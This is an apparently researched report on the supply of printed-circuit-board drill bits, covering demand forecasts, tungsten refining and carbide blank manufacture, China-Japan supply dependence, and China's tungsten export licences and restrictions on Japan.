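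Orders can also rise because customers are afraid of running out. The same source told Cailianshe that board factories were hoarding materials and tools, and that drill makers had almost no stock. The second claim does not fit well with the accounts of Guangdong Dtech Technology, the largest producer, whose inventories grew from 580 million yuan to 1,247 million in six months. Finished and half-finished goods made up 432 million of the increase. Some of this may be stock kept at customers' premises, and some may be ordinary bits rather than the thin, long ones that are in short supply. Still, Dtech was making goods faster than it was selling them.

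Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should add to demand for drill bits. Chief executive Jensen Huang told shareholders that the platform, which comes before Rubin Ultra, was in full production. Supply-chain sources told Cailianshe that volumes would climb from the third quarter of 2026. They expected use of the thinnest, longest bits to grow very quickly ("exponentially", in their words) but gave no figures.

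### Forecasts for the drill bit market

Forecasters roughly agree on the size of the market in 2025 but not on how fast it will grow. 中财网 puts worldwide sales of circuit-board bits at about 6 billion yuan in 2025, up from 4.1 billion in 2021. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan expects about 10 billion yuan in 2030. The commercial report *Global PCB Drills Market Growth 2025-2031* gives a similar 2025 figure, in dollars, but predicts much slower growth.

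Brokers are far more optimistic. They estimate that AI servers alone will need 14.88 billion yuan's worth of bits in 2030, according to 央视财经. 金融界's *德邦证券：AI服务器及PCB钻针耗材需求景气* (2026) reports Debon Securities' forecast of the number of bits needed for all uses.

| Forecast | What it covers | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global PCB Drills Market Growth* | Sales of all circuit-board bits | $818 million (2025) | $1,068 million (2031) | 4.6% |
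| Frost & Sullivan | Sales of all circuit-board bits | 6 billion yuan (2025) | 10 billion yuan (2030) | 11% |
| Debon Securities | Number of circuit-board bits | 3.53 billion (2025) | 10.36 billion (2028) | 43% |
| Brokers cited by 央视财经 | Sales of bits for AI servers | 1.93 billion yuan (2026) | 14.88 billion yuan (2030) | 67% |

These forecasts cannot all be right, because the brokers' figure for AI servers alone in 2030 is about one and a half times Frost & Sullivan's figure for the whole market. Part of the gap comes from price. The brokers' totals imply that the average bit for an AI server will cost 3.8 yuan in 2030, up from 2.4 yuan in 2026. 中财网 reports that advanced coated bits cost three to five times as much as ordinary ones, so a shift toward them could raise the average that far even if the price of each type stayed the same.

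The brokers also disagree with each other. Debon expects annual demand to rise by 6.8 billion bits between 2025 and 2028, whereas annual demand from AI servers is forecast to rise by only 3.1 billion between 2026 and 2030. Either Debon expects AI boards to use up far more bits, or much of the growth it predicts comes from other products.

Debon's model is more useful for the timing of the shortage. It shows a surplus in 2025, when the industry could supply 3.87 billion bits and customers needed 3.53 billion. Supply then grows by 34% a year, more slowly than demand, until the industry is about 1 billion bits short in 2028. These totals cover all types of bit, and Debon considers advanced bits for AI boards scarcer than the rest. If the model is about right, the industry had enough capacity overall shortly before the shortage, and rising demand must have caused shortages of the thin, long and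 coated bits first.

Each forecaster has customers to please. In its note, Debon recommends shares in Guangdong Dtech Technology (Dtech) and several of its competitors, which would benefit from a shortage. Dtech uses Frost & Sullivan's figures to describe its own market position. Prismark, a consultancy that follows the circuit-board industry, has less reason to exaggerate the need for drill bits. Dtech cites Prismark's forecast that the world will produce $95.8 billion of circuit boards in 2026, 12.5% more than in 2025. The forecast covers the value of all kinds of boards, so the use of drill bits could still rise much faster.

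### Orders for drilling machines

Board factories' spending on drilling machines is another sign of demand. A factory can cancel an order for bits at little cost, but it buys a machine expecting to drill for years. In October 2026, the Taiwanese machine maker Tongtai said it had "order visibility" for its circuit-board drilling equipment through the end of 2027 (Kuo, 2026, *AI server demand lifts Tongtai drilling orders through 2027*). Tongtai was promoting its machines at a trade show at the time, and "order visibility" can include orders that customers have discussed but not signed.

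Worldwide sales of drilling machines should grow from $1.47 billion in 2024 to $2.68 billion in 2029, according to 金融界's *东北证券：AI算力时代被重估的“卖铲”环节* (2026). Northeast Securities took the figures from the prospectus of Han's CNC, which makes such machines. According to the same note, making holes accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of processing a board, which helps explain why factories would pay for better equipment.

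Machine sales are forecast to grow 11.5% a year from 2025, far below Debon's figure of 43% for bits. The two figures can both be right because new machines add to those that factories already own, and each machine needs more bits when they wear out sooner. If drill life falls from 1,000 holes to 250, a spindle that drills the same number of holes per day will use four times as many bits.

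## From tungsten ore to a finished drill bit

Miners sell tungsten as concentrated ore. Refiners turn it into a pure chemical and then into powder, carbide makers fuse the powder into thin rods called drill blanks, and toolmakers grind the blanks into bits. China dominates mining and refining, and the largest bit maker is Chinese. But Japanese firms make nearly all of the finest blanks, largely from Chinese tungsten, so Chinese makers of very thin bits depend on imported blanks.

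### Ore and concentrate

Most tungsten ore contains less than 1.5% tungsten oxide. The two main tungsten minerals are wolframite, which contains iron and manganese, and scheelite, which contains calcium. Mills crush the rock until the mineral grains come loose. Both minerals are dense, so gravity separates them from most of the other rock. Magnets then pick out wolframite, while scheelite goes through froth flotation, in which air bubbles carry the mineral to the surface of a tank. The concentrate is typically about 65% tungsten oxide.

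China mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tonnes of tungsten in 2025, or 79%, according to *Tungsten*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (Saloum, 2026). Vietnam came second with 3,000 tonnes and Kazakhstan third with 2,400, mostly from a deposit that had just begun production. China also has just over half of the world's reserves.

These figures are estimates. Saloum shows Chinese output unchanged from 2024, whereas Project Blue's *Will developments in China drive tungsten prices to new highs in 2026?* (2026) estimates that it fell by 10%. The disagreement hardly affects China's share, which would fall only to 77% if the official US figure for Chinese output were cut by 10%.

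### Ammonium paratungstate

A refinery dissolves the concentrate in a hot alkaline solution and filters out the solids. It then removes impurities such as silicon, phosphorus and arsenic. Molybdenum is among the hardest to remove because it is chemically similar to tungsten. The refinery then replaces the sodium in the solution with ammonium and boils it. As the water boils off, crystals of ammonium paratungstate (APT) form, and most of the remaining impurities stay in the liquid.

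APT makes up more than 70% of the intermediate products of tungsten smelting, according to *Tungsten Value-Chain Deep Research* (2026) by the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). It is also the usual price benchmark. Traders quote its price per metric ton unit (mtu), which is 10 kg of contained tungsten oxide, or 7.93 kg of tungsten.

Refining seems to be even more concentrated than mining. The commodity data firm SunSirs, citing Shanghai Metals Market, says China has over 90% of the world's capacity for smelting and processing tungsten and over 70% of its capacity for cemented carbide. But China's share of actual powder output must be lower than 90%. Global Tungsten & Powders in Pennsylvania made more than 12,000 of the 117,000 tonnes of tungsten powder produced in 2025, or about 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. plant that helps make smartphones and bullets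 finds new suppliers* (2026), and Wolfram Bergbau und Hütten in Austria makes powder too. Both sources can be right if many Chinese plants were running below capacity.

Buyers outside China could not easily switch to the Pennsylvania plant. Its owner told The Philadelphia Inquirer early in 2026 that it had sold its output for the next six to nine months and that some customers were "desperate".

### Oxide, metal and carbide powder

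Heating APT to between 400 and 800°C drives off ammonia and water and leaves tungsten oxide. Hydrogen then removes the oxygen at about 700 to 1,000°C:

WO₃ + 3H₂ → W + 3H₂O

This reaction largely determines how coarse the metal powder will be. Grains range from 0.1 to 60 µm across, depending on furnace conditions. Water vapour helps tungsten move from small grains to larger ones. To keep the powder fine, the operator uses a lower temperature, spreads the oxide in a thin layer and blows plenty of dry hydrogen over it to carry the vapour away. A furnace therefore tends to produce fine powder more slowly than coarse powder.

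Another furnace heats the metal with carbon black, usually at 1,400 to 1,800°C:

W + C → WC

The resulting tungsten carbide is about 6.1% carbon by weight. The grains can grow again in this furnace. Sumitomo Electric, a leading Japanese maker of drill blanks, developed a way to make carbide directly from the oxide, without producing metal powder first. Gotou's *The Trend of Microdrills for PCB*, a paper from the company's carbide subsidiary, explains that the powder then spends less time at high temperature. This allowed Sumitomo to mass-produce grains of 0.3 µm and later 0.2 µm.

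World totals for tungsten powder are therefore a poor guide to the supply for thin bits, which need these very fine grades. Much of the total also comes from scrap, which provides 70% of the tungsten used at the Pennsylvania plant. When Gotou was writing, however, quality problems still limited the use of recycled material in ultra-fine carbide.

### Making a drill blank

*組織均質化による高信頼PCBドリル用素材* (Yamakawa, Koyoshi and colleagues) describes how Sumitomo made its drill blanks in 2016. A machine mixed tungsten carbide powder and cobalt powder in a liquid, with a small amount of an additive that slows grain growth. Hard beads stirred through the liquid broke up clumps. Workers dried the mixture, kneaded it with a lubricant, pushed it through a die to form a long thin rod and cut the rod into lengths.

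The rods then go into a furnace at more than 1,300°C, a step called sintering. The cobalt melts and flows between the carbide grains, which stay solid but move closer together, so the rod shrinks. Afterwards, hot gas at high pressure squeezes the rod so that cobalt fills the remaining pores. Yamakawa and colleagues say Sumitomo does this to all its carbide for circuit-board drills.

Makers of solid carbide bits, which have no steel shank, can press the powder into shape instead of extruding it. Extrusion suits the thinner rods that most bits now use, but it needs much more wax than pressing does. The extra wax makes the rod shrink more and pores form more easily, though it also protects the powder from the air.

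That protection matters because fine powder oxidises easily, and the oxygen later removes carbon from the rod. Too little carbon produces a brittle compound, while too much leaves specks of free carbon, and both weaken the material. For one of Sumitomo's main grades, the acceptable range of carbon content spans 0.1% or less, according to Gotou. The company keeps the variation between batches of powder below 0.03% and controls the temperature and humidity of the factory. Even then, rods from different parts of one furnace can differ, because those that lose their wax first absorb wax from the others and end up with more carbon.

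### Grain size, cobalt and pores

The figures below come from Sumitomo Electric's *Carbide Rod for Endmills, Drills & Reamers*. Bending strength is the stress at which a test bar snaps. Harder grades resist wear better.

| Grain size | Cobalt by weight | Bending strength | Hardness (Rockwell A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 µm | 10% | 3.8 GPa | 91.4 |
| 0.5 µm | 10% | 4.0 GPa | 92.4 |
| 0.3 µm | 10% | 4.1 GPa | 93.0 |
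| 0.3 µm | 8% | 3.8 GPa | 93.6 |
| 0.3 µm | 12% | 4.4 GPa | 92.5 |
| 0.2 µm | 9% | 4.0 GPa | 93.5 |

The figures confirm the benefit of finer grains. At a grain size of 0.3 µm, more cobalt makes the carbide stronger but softer. Extra cobalt also makes the rod less stiff, so the bit bends more and drills less accurate holes. Sumitomo Electric's *SCI 21-22 General Catalog* lists the grade with 12% cobalt for small circuit-board drills and the grade with 0.2 µm grains for ultra-small ones.

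But finer grains also make carbide less tough, meaning that cracks spread through it more easily, so the cutting edge may chip.

These are average properties, but a thin bit breaks at its weakest point. Yamakawa and colleagues found carbide grains up to about 15 µm across in Sumitomo's earlier material, even though the powder averaged less than 0.5 µm. The solid core of a 0.1 mm bit is only 30 to 50 µm thick, so one of these grains could span a third to half of its thickness.

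Okuno, Hirose and colleagues, also at Sumitomo, report that ultra-fine powder usually causes the coarse grains. Grains smaller than 0.1 µm dissolve in the molten cobalt, and the tungsten carbide then settles on larger grains and makes them grow. A blank maker therefore cannot get a finer-grained rod just by buying finer powder. The powder also has to be uniform, and the growth-slowing additive has to reach every part of it.

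Yamakawa and colleagues counted four grains larger than 10 µm in every 10 mm² of the old material. From this we can roughly estimate how many would be in the core of one bit:

n = N × V ÷ d

Here N is the number of coarse grains per mm² of a cut surface, V is the volume of the core in mm³ and d is the average width of the grains in millimetres. If the core of a 0.1 mm bit is 0.04 mm thick and 2 mm long, and the coarse grains average 0.012 mm wide, then n is about 0.08. Roughly one bit in twelve would therefore have a coarse grain in its core. A 0.3 mm bit with 5.5 mm flutes would usually have two or three in its core, but each would span only about a tenth of the core's thickness. Carbide that works well in ordinary bits can therefore be too unreliable for the thinnest ones.

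If the cobalt is spread unevenly, patches with too much of it are softer and wear away first. The unevenly worn tip then meets more resistance and drills less accurately.

Sumitomo fixed both faults by changing the powders, the mixing and the sintering temperature. Its old mixer stirred the ingredients for more than ten hours with 5 mm beads, which made the soft cobalt clump together again, so the company switched to a machine that spreads the powders more gently. The sintering temperature was a compromise, because too much heat produces coarse grains and too little leaves pores.

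The new material had no grains larger than 1 µm in the area examined. The researchers made bits from both materials and drilled stacks of seven boards, using six bits of each kind in each test. Under an unusually heavy load, some of the old bits broke before the limit of 5,500 holes, but none of the new ones did. In a separate test of 3,500 holes, the new bits were more accurate. The samples were small and Sumitomo was testing its own product, but the results fit the explanation.

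### Grinding and inspection

According to Union Tool's *Drill Manufacturing Process*, a toolmaker first tests the bending strength of the carbide rods and inspects them visually to remove defective ones. Workers cut the rods into short pieces, join each piece to a shank, and check that the two are in line and that the joint can withstand a pull. Machines then grind the carbide to its final diameter and, after another inspection, cut the flutes and the point.

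Union Tool checks 14 features of the bit's shape at this last grinding stage, including core thickness and whether the chisel edge is centred. After the bit is cleaned, an automatic camera system inspects it for chips and measures it again. Some bits also get a coating.

A standard bit made entirely of carbide would weigh a little over 4 g. The calculation here assumes a bit with a steel shank and a carbide piece 1.5 mm wide and 10 mm long, which would weigh about 0.26 g and contain 0.22 g of tungsten. At that weight, the 3.53 billion bits that Debon Securities estimates customers needed in 2025 would contain about 780 tonnes of tungsten, less than 1% of what the world mined. Even at twice that weight, circuit-board drilling would be a very small use of the metal. The difficulty is getting that tungsten to the few companies that can make suitable blanks.

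Bit making is concentrated too, though less so than refining. The five largest companies sold about 75% of the world's circuit-board bits in 2024. Dtech's share rose from 19% in 2020 to 26.5% in 2023, according to the broker's report *PCB 主业业绩拐点持续兑现，切入机器人赛道打开成长空间* (2025). Its share reached 28.9% in the first half of 2025, and by July the company could make more than 100 million bits a month.

Comparable recent shares for Jinzhou, Union Tool and Topoint are hard to find. Even with enough blanks, drill bit makers can run short of grinding and coating capacity. Topoint was using more than 90% of its drill bit capacity and still could not fully meet demand, according to DIGITIMES's *PCB drill bit maker Topoint sees tight supply of high-end coated drills*.

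### The loop between China and Japan

Sumitomo and other Japanese firms supply about 30% of the drill blanks sold in China, Cailianshe reported on 1 July 2026. They have almost the whole market for the high-end blanks used in long bits thinner than 0.2 mm. Mitsubishi Materials is another Japanese supplier.

The Japanese firms depend on China in turn. Gotou wrote that the world relied on China for more than 80% of its tungsten and that Sumitomo needed to find other suppliers faster. Cailianshe reported that the Japanese firms ran short of raw material in 2026 and cut their deliveries of blanks, but found that rumours of a complete stop were false. China's restrictions on exports to Japan can therefore hurt Chinese bit makers.

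Cailianshe does not give the source of its market-share figures or say whether they measure value or quantity. But Dtech's purchases broadly support them. Its largest supplier in 2022, an agent for Japanese carbide rods, accounted for 14.4% of the company's purchases.

Dtech's exposure has probably grown since then, because it sells more thin bits. Those of 0.2 mm or less made up 21% of the bits it sold in 2024, according to *PCB 主业业绩拐点持续兑现，切入机器人赛道打开成长空间*, and about a third of its sales in the first half of 2026. Not all of them need Japanese blanks, so these figures are upper limits on the share that do. The company usually holds less than three months' stock of metal, so a long supply interruption would soon affect production.

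So far the damage seems limited. Dtech told Cailianshe that the tungsten shortage had affected its foreign suppliers somewhat, but that its own orders were still arriving because it was a long-standing customer. Others in the industry said China had enough blanks overall, apart from some high-end types. Dtech and the Chinese blank makers have reasons to reassure investors, but they did not deny that the finest blanks were scarce.

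This loop makes it harder to judge the export controls by comparing toolmakers inside and outside China. China's own rules could leave a Chinese company making 0.15 mm bits short of blanks, while another making 0.4 mm bits from Chinese carbide had enough.

Some Japanese capacity may also disappear permanently. The toolmaker Dijet decided to stop making certain carbide round bars because replacing its old equipment was not worthwhile at current costs, according to M Report's *Tool Manufacturers Strengthen Supply Chains as Tungsten Prices Surge* (2026). These bars may be unrelated to circuit boards, but the decision shows that expensive tungsten can discourage the investment needed to keep making carbide rods.

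### Why new blanks take so long to qualify

To find out whether a new blank is good enough, a bit maker has to grind a large number of bits and drill with them. It cannot tell from a data sheet, because the dangerous defects are rare and the maker can inspect only a small part of each rod without destroying the rod.

By a standard statistical rule, if none of n bits breaks, we can be 95% confident that the true breakage rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that fewer than one bit in 1,000 breaks would therefore require testing about 3,000 bits without a failure. At 2,000 holes per bit, that is 6 million holes. One spindle drilling five holes a second would take about two weeks, and a machine with six spindles a little over two days.

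A drilling trial is fairly quick, but one success only shows that one batch was good. Carbon content and grain growth can vary between batches and even within a furnace, so the bit maker has to test blanks from several production runs. It may also need to adjust its grinding machines to the new material.

The board factory then runs its own tests, and usually takes six to twelve months to approve a supplier of drilling tools. It checks how long the bits last and how many good boards they produce. The factory has little reason to hurry, because bad holes can escape the electrical test. A bit maker that changes its blanks without warning risks losing the customer.

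The blank maker also has to produce good rods consistently in large quantities. Jia Pang, a partner at Frost & Sullivan in China, told Cailianshe that high-end blanks require a mature process, stable yields and a long customer approval period, and that Chinese firms still trailed Sumitomo in the finest sizes. Xinrui, one of those firms, was already selling blanks for 0.25 mm bits in bulk by July 2026, but customers were still testing its 0.2 mm version.

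## China's tungsten export controls and mining quotas

Chinese companies need a government licence to export tungsten carbide powder, the main ingredient of drill blanks, but they can normally export blanks and finished drill bits without one. The controls therefore most affect foreign companies that make their own carbide, especially those in Japan. China's exports to Japan of the tungsten chemical APT fell by 77% in 2025 and stopped in 2026.

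### The licence requirement of February 2025

China's Ministry of Commerce and its customs administration introduced the licences on 4 February 2025 in *Announcement No. 10 of 2025*, which took effect the same day. It covers certain products of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. China classes these as dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The tungsten products are:

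- APT, tungsten oxide and most tungsten carbide
- large pieces of tungsten, either nearly pure or mixed with copper or silver
- strong, very dense alloys of tungsten with nickel and either iron or copper
- the technology for producing any of these

Drill makers depend on the first group. The controls on the other groups don't cover anything like a drill blank. Solid tungsten, for example, needs a licence only if the piece is big enough to yield a large part, such as a cylinder 120 mm across and 50 mm long. The controls also cover technology, including process settings, so a Chinese company would need permission to show a foreign one how to make APT or carbide powder.

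### Why drill bits and blanks do not need a licence

The announcement left exporters unsure how to distinguish carbide powder from carbide products. The ministry answered their questions on 28 February 2025, using sintering to distinguish the two. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, translated the answers in *中国商務部による希土類関連品目等の両用品目に関するQAについて* (2025).

| Product | Does a Chinese exporter need a licence? |
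|---|---|
| APT | Yes |
| Tungsten oxide | Yes |
| Tungsten carbide powder | Yes |
| Carbide powder mixed with cobalt, before sintering | Yes |
| Sintered carbide rods, including drill blanks | No |
| Finished carbide drill bits | No |
| Carbide scrap | No |

The scope of the controls is less clear for some products. The ministry requires a licence for "simple mixtures" containing carbide powder but exempts "tungsten carbide alloy powder", and its answers do not explain how to tell the two apart. It also exempts ammonium metatungstate, which is chemically similar to APT. Tungsten metal powder is not on the 2025 list, although an older entry may cover some grades.

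Although drill bits are exempt, the ministry could still stop a shipment of them without changing the control list. Under Article 12 of China's Export Control Law, even unlisted goods need a licence if the exporter knows, or should know, that they could endanger national security and interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism. The ministry can also impose the requirement by notifying the exporter. CISTEC's *中国両用品目輸出許可申請表作成ガイドラインの公表等について* (2025) notes that the ministry attached this condition to its answer on sintered carbide in March 2025. CISTEC considers the phrase "national security and interests" too vague for companies to predict how officials will apply it.

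In ordinary cases, though, a Japanese company can buy a finished Chinese drill bit more easily than the powder to make one. That gives Chinese toolmakers an advantage over foreign competitors, whether or not the ministry intended it. The advantage is smaller for the thinnest bits, because Chinese toolmakers need Japanese blanks to make them.

### The approved exporters

China also limits which companies may export tungsten. The Commerce Ministry calls the permitted companies state trading enterprises, although its conditions for qualifying do not mention state ownership. This system is older than the licences and has a different official purpose, protecting resources and the environment.

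SMM's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce on the Application Requirements and Procedures* (2025) lists the conditions for exporting tungsten in 2026 and 2027. Producers and traders need a bank credit line of at least 200 million yuan. Existing exporters must have exported some tungsten in every year from 2022 to 2024. A producer applying for the first time must have supplied an average of at least 2,000 tonnes a year for export over the previous three years, measured as the equivalent weight of APT. That is roughly a tenth of China's annual tungsten exports, so few newcomers can qualify. The ministry may relax the conditions for high-technology products.

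Sixteen companies applied. The ministry found that 14 existing exporters and one newcomer met the conditions, according to GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Commerce publishes the audit results of state-owned trading enterprises* (2025). Outlook Money's *China Lists Companies Allowed To Export Silver In 2026-2027*, citing Reuters, also gives the final number as 15.

Companies on this list still need a dual-use licence, so a foreign buyer of APT has to find one of the 15 that is willing to sell, and that company then has to obtain a licence. If the ministry keeps the rule requiring companies to export every year, a company that goes a whole year without getting a licence could also lose its place on the list.

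### Applying for a licence

Suppose a Japanese carbide maker orders 10 tonnes of tungsten carbide powder from an approved Chinese exporter. Under the ministry's application guide, which CISTEC translated, the exporter has to apply using an online form. Its provincial commerce department forwards the application to the ministry in Beijing, and there is no fee.

The exporter submits the contract, a technical description of the powder and identity documents for its managers. The Japanese company must provide a signed certificate naming the end user and end use, and a business profile that gives its assets, number of employees and main products. It can add photographs of its factory to the profile. If the sale goes through a trading house, the exporter must explain the trading house's role or provide the trading house's contracts with the two companies.

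The end use must be specific. For graphite, the ministry accepts making firebricks, for example, but rejects general descriptions of an industry. By that standard, "drill blanks for circuit boards" would probably be specific enough, but "industrial tools" would not. The Chinese and English descriptions must match, and the ministry lists poor translation as a common mistake.

The exporter may also have to justify the quantity, which it can do with the buyer's past purchases, production capacity and customer demand. Japanese carbide makers would not normally want a Chinese supplier to have this information, since China has its own carbide industry.

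Test samples also need a licence. A blank maker that wants to try powder from a new Chinese supplier has to get one before it can sinter a test rod, which makes changing suppliers even slower.

A licence is usually valid for six months and covers one shipment. An exporter that plans to send an order in parts can request up to 12 licences in one application. Companies with a good compliance system and a stable set of customers can apply for a general licence, which lasts up to three years and covers repeated shipments. The ministry treats goods shipped before the licence is obtained as unlicensed exports.

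### How delay can work as a refusal

The ministry has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on an application. The wait can be much longer, because several steps stop or restart the clock:

- If officials return the application for more documents, the 45 days start when they receive the complete set.
- Time spent checking the exporter or end user, consulting experts or visiting a site does not count.
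- If an export could seriously affect national security, the ministry sends the case to the State Council, China's cabinet, or to both the State Council and the Central Military Commission. The deadline then no longer applies.

The ministry can therefore delay an order indefinitely without refusing it or announcing a ban. This hurts the buyer almost as much as a refusal, because a factory cannot plan production around powder that may never arrive. Some exporters may stop applying for licences they do not expect to get.

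The effect of the rules is hard to measure because customs figures count only the goods that left the country. A month with no exports could mean that the ministry refused every application, that it had not yet decided, or that nobody applied.

### The restrictions on Japan

In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in parliament that Japan's armed forces could respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan in support of the United States. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, demanded a retraction, and Takaichi refused.

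On 6 January 2026, the Commerce Ministry banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users and for military purposes. It also banned exporting them to any other end user, or for any other use, that would help raise Japan's military strength. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026), a review by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes the ban as part of a trend towards controls aimed at particular countries. The first such measure, in December 2024, targeted the United States.

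The ministry did not specify which items it meant (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). Since the ban refers to dual-use items in general, it includes APT, tungsten oxide and carbide powder. A Japanese toolmaker with only civilian customers can still apply for these. But the last part of the ban is very broad. A carbide company may sell the same grade of rod to toolmakers that supply car plants and toolmakers that supply arms factories, and it may not know where every tool ends up. The Commerce Ministry decides whether such sales contribute to Japan's military strength.

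China's Ministry of Commerce barred 20 named Japanese entities from receiving dual-use items on 24 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control order including 20 Japanese entities* (2026). It added another 20 in late June, according to a Kyodo news agency report in Japan Today, *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. The second group included subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, a separate company from the blank maker Mitsubishi Materials.

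### Re-exports and informants

China's figures for tungsten exports to Japan cover only direct trade, and Japanese buyers may still obtain some Chinese tungsten through other countries. A South Korean company, for example, could import Chinese ammonium paratungstate (APT), turn it into carbide powder and sell the powder to Japan. Chinese customs would record only the export to South Korea.

Such trade carries legal risks. The Chinese exporter must declare the country of final use and explain any indirect route. Under the January announcement, anyone who illegally passes dual-use items on to the banned Japanese users also faces possible legal action. China similarly barred foreign companies from supplying dual-use items of Chinese origin to 14 EU entities when it put them on its control list in July 2026, with fines and confiscation as penalties, according to CMS's *China expands reporting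 regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* (2026).

It is less clear whether powder made in South Korea from Chinese APT still counts as Chinese. CISTEC fears that China will claim control over foreign goods containing even a trace of a listed mineral. Its evidence comes mainly from rare earths, where the ministry requires a licence for some mixtures with as little as 0.15% of a listed compound. The ministry's answers on tungsten are more lenient and exempt sintered products made almost entirely of carbide.

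On 24 June 2026, the ministry invited any person or organisation to report exports of "strategic mineral dual-use items" made without a licence or beyond its terms, according to Sinocism's translation of the notice, *MOFCOM Announcement No. 26 of 2026* (2026). CMS lists other reportable offences, including routing goods through a third country and altering or dismantling products to avoid the licence requirement. Freight companies, customs agents, online marketplaces and banks can also be at fault if they knowingly help.

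The offence of altering products may matter for carbide. Because scrap and sintered pieces are exempt, a buyer could in theory import and recycle them into powder. A Chinese seller who shaped carbide into crude blocks for this purpose would now risk being reported by a competitor or an employee.

CMS describes the notice as applying to rare earths. In a 2026 article in its journal, CISTEC acknowledges that the ministry did not define "strategic minerals" but expects the term to include tungsten and gallium. CISTEC's reading seems better, because China controls tungsten under the same export law and the notice is not limited to rare earths. The rules took effect on 1 July. They offer rewards to informants who give their names and lighter penalties to companies that report themselves. The ministry defended them as common international practice.

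Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026) connects the notice with a wider increase in enforcement, including cases against Chinese exporters. In May, Chinese authorities detained two Japanese employees of the Fuji Electric group in Dalian for allegedly trying to take rare-earth products abroad. The case did not involve tungsten, but it would make many tungsten traders more cautious about doubtful orders from Japan.

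### The truce with the United States

The trade truce between China and the United States seems to have left the tungsten licences in place, because China did not include tungsten when it suspended export restrictions on other materials. The suspension applies to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials bound for the United States and lasts until 27 November 2026, according to MLex's *China suspends export curbs on critical minerals to US until late 2026*.

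The suspended restrictions singled out the United States, while the tungsten licences apply to every destination, which probably explains why China kept the licences. American buyers of Chinese tungsten therefore still depended on licences during the truce, but they did not face the additional restrictions on Japan.

### What the trade figures show

China exported 688 tonnes of ammonium paratungstate (APT) to Japan in 2024 and 158 tonnes in 2025, according to Chinese customs figures that NHK reported. It has exported none to Japan since January 2026, according to ifeng's Chinese summary of the NHK report, *对日稀有金属钨出口直接归零，日本产业界叫苦不迭* (2026).

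Other sources support these numbers. SMM put China's APT exports to all countries at 782 tonnes in 2024, which means Japan bought 88% of them. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (June 2026), found that exports of some key intermediate forms of tungsten had fallen to zero in January and stayed there. Kyodo dated the halt in "some tungsten items" to February. The two agencies may have been looking at different products.

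But APT made up only about 4% of China's tungsten exports in 2024. The table shows SMM's figures for the three main groups that now need a licence. The last column is an estimate based on the chemical formulas.

| Product | Exports in 2023 | Exports in 2024 | Tungsten contained, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 803 tonnes | 782 tonnes | 550 tonnes |
| Tungsten oxides | 2,699 tonnes | 3,190 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes |
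| Tungsten carbides | 4,433 tonnes | 4,147 tonnes | 3,900 tonnes |

China's carbide exports contained about seven times as much tungsten as its APT exports. Carbide powder is also closer to what a blank maker needs, and Sumitomo can make carbide directly from oxide. So the fall in APT exports to zero is good evidence of how strictly China treats Japan, but it does not measure how much tungsten Japan has lost. The Straits Times describes the measures as "well short of a blanket ban", since some refined tungsten metal still reached Japan in smaller amounts.

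Even so, the missing APT is a large amount compared with what drill makers need. The 688 tonnes Japan bought in 2024 contained about 480 tonnes of tungsten. At an estimated 0.22 g per bit, that is more than half of what all the world's circuit-board bits would have needed in 2025. Japan uses most of its tungsten for other things, so many kinds of toolmakers have to compete for what remains.

The dispute over Takaichi's remarks cannot have caused most of the decline. At the 2024 rate, Japan would have received about 570 tonnes of APT in the first ten months of 2025, before she made the remarks. It received 158 tonnes in the whole year, so at least 410 tonnes of the shortfall came before the dispute, while Japan faced the same licence rules as everyone else. Some buyers may have stocked up in advance or found other suppliers.

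Ordinary paperwork does not explain the complete halt in exports in 2026. An exporter who applied on 7 January, the day after the new restrictions, should have had an answer in the second half of March if the ministry kept to its deadline. The Straits Times reported in late June that exports were still at zero. Either the ministry was refusing or holding back applications for civilian buyers too, or exporters assumed that it would.

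### Mining quotas

China's mining quotas limit the supply of tungsten to everyone, including Chinese toolmakers, while its export licences affect only the tungsten that leaves the country. The Ministry of Natural Resources caps national output of tungsten concentrate and divides the total among the provinces. The quotas are measured in tonnes of concentrate containing 65% tungsten oxide, each of which holds only about 515 kg of tungsten. They therefore look almost twice as large as Saloum's mine output figures, which count the metal alone.

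*China's Tungsten Export Restrictions Impact Global Industry* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that China reduced its mining quotas in 2025 and attributes the rise in tungsten prices to both the cuts and the export controls. Output does not necessarily fall by the same amount as the quota, because mines may produce more or less than their share. Saloum and Project Blue disagree about whether Chinese output fell at all in 2025.

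The 10% fall in mine output that Project Blue estimates would remove 6,700 tonnes of tungsten, almost as much as China's 2024 exports of APT, oxides and carbides contained. If that estimate is right, the lost output could have tightened the world market about as much as a total ban on those exports. The export controls explain much more of the shortage if Saloum is right.

Export controls on their own should leave more tungsten in China and make it cheaper there. But a cut in mining leaves less material for Chinese carbide makers as well as foreign ones.

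### Why China imposed the controls

The stated purpose of the licences in Announcement No. 10 is to protect national security and meet international obligations against the spread of weapons. A ministry spokesperson called the controls common international practice, according to Beijing Review's *China announces export controls on items related to tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum* (2025).

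Parts of the list fit this explanation. Armies use dense tungsten alloys in armour-piercing ammunition, and the size limits for solid tungsten match those in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles. But the regime does not cover APT or ordinary carbide powder, which mostly end up in civilian tools. China Money Network puts military uses at a small percentage of annual tungsten production.

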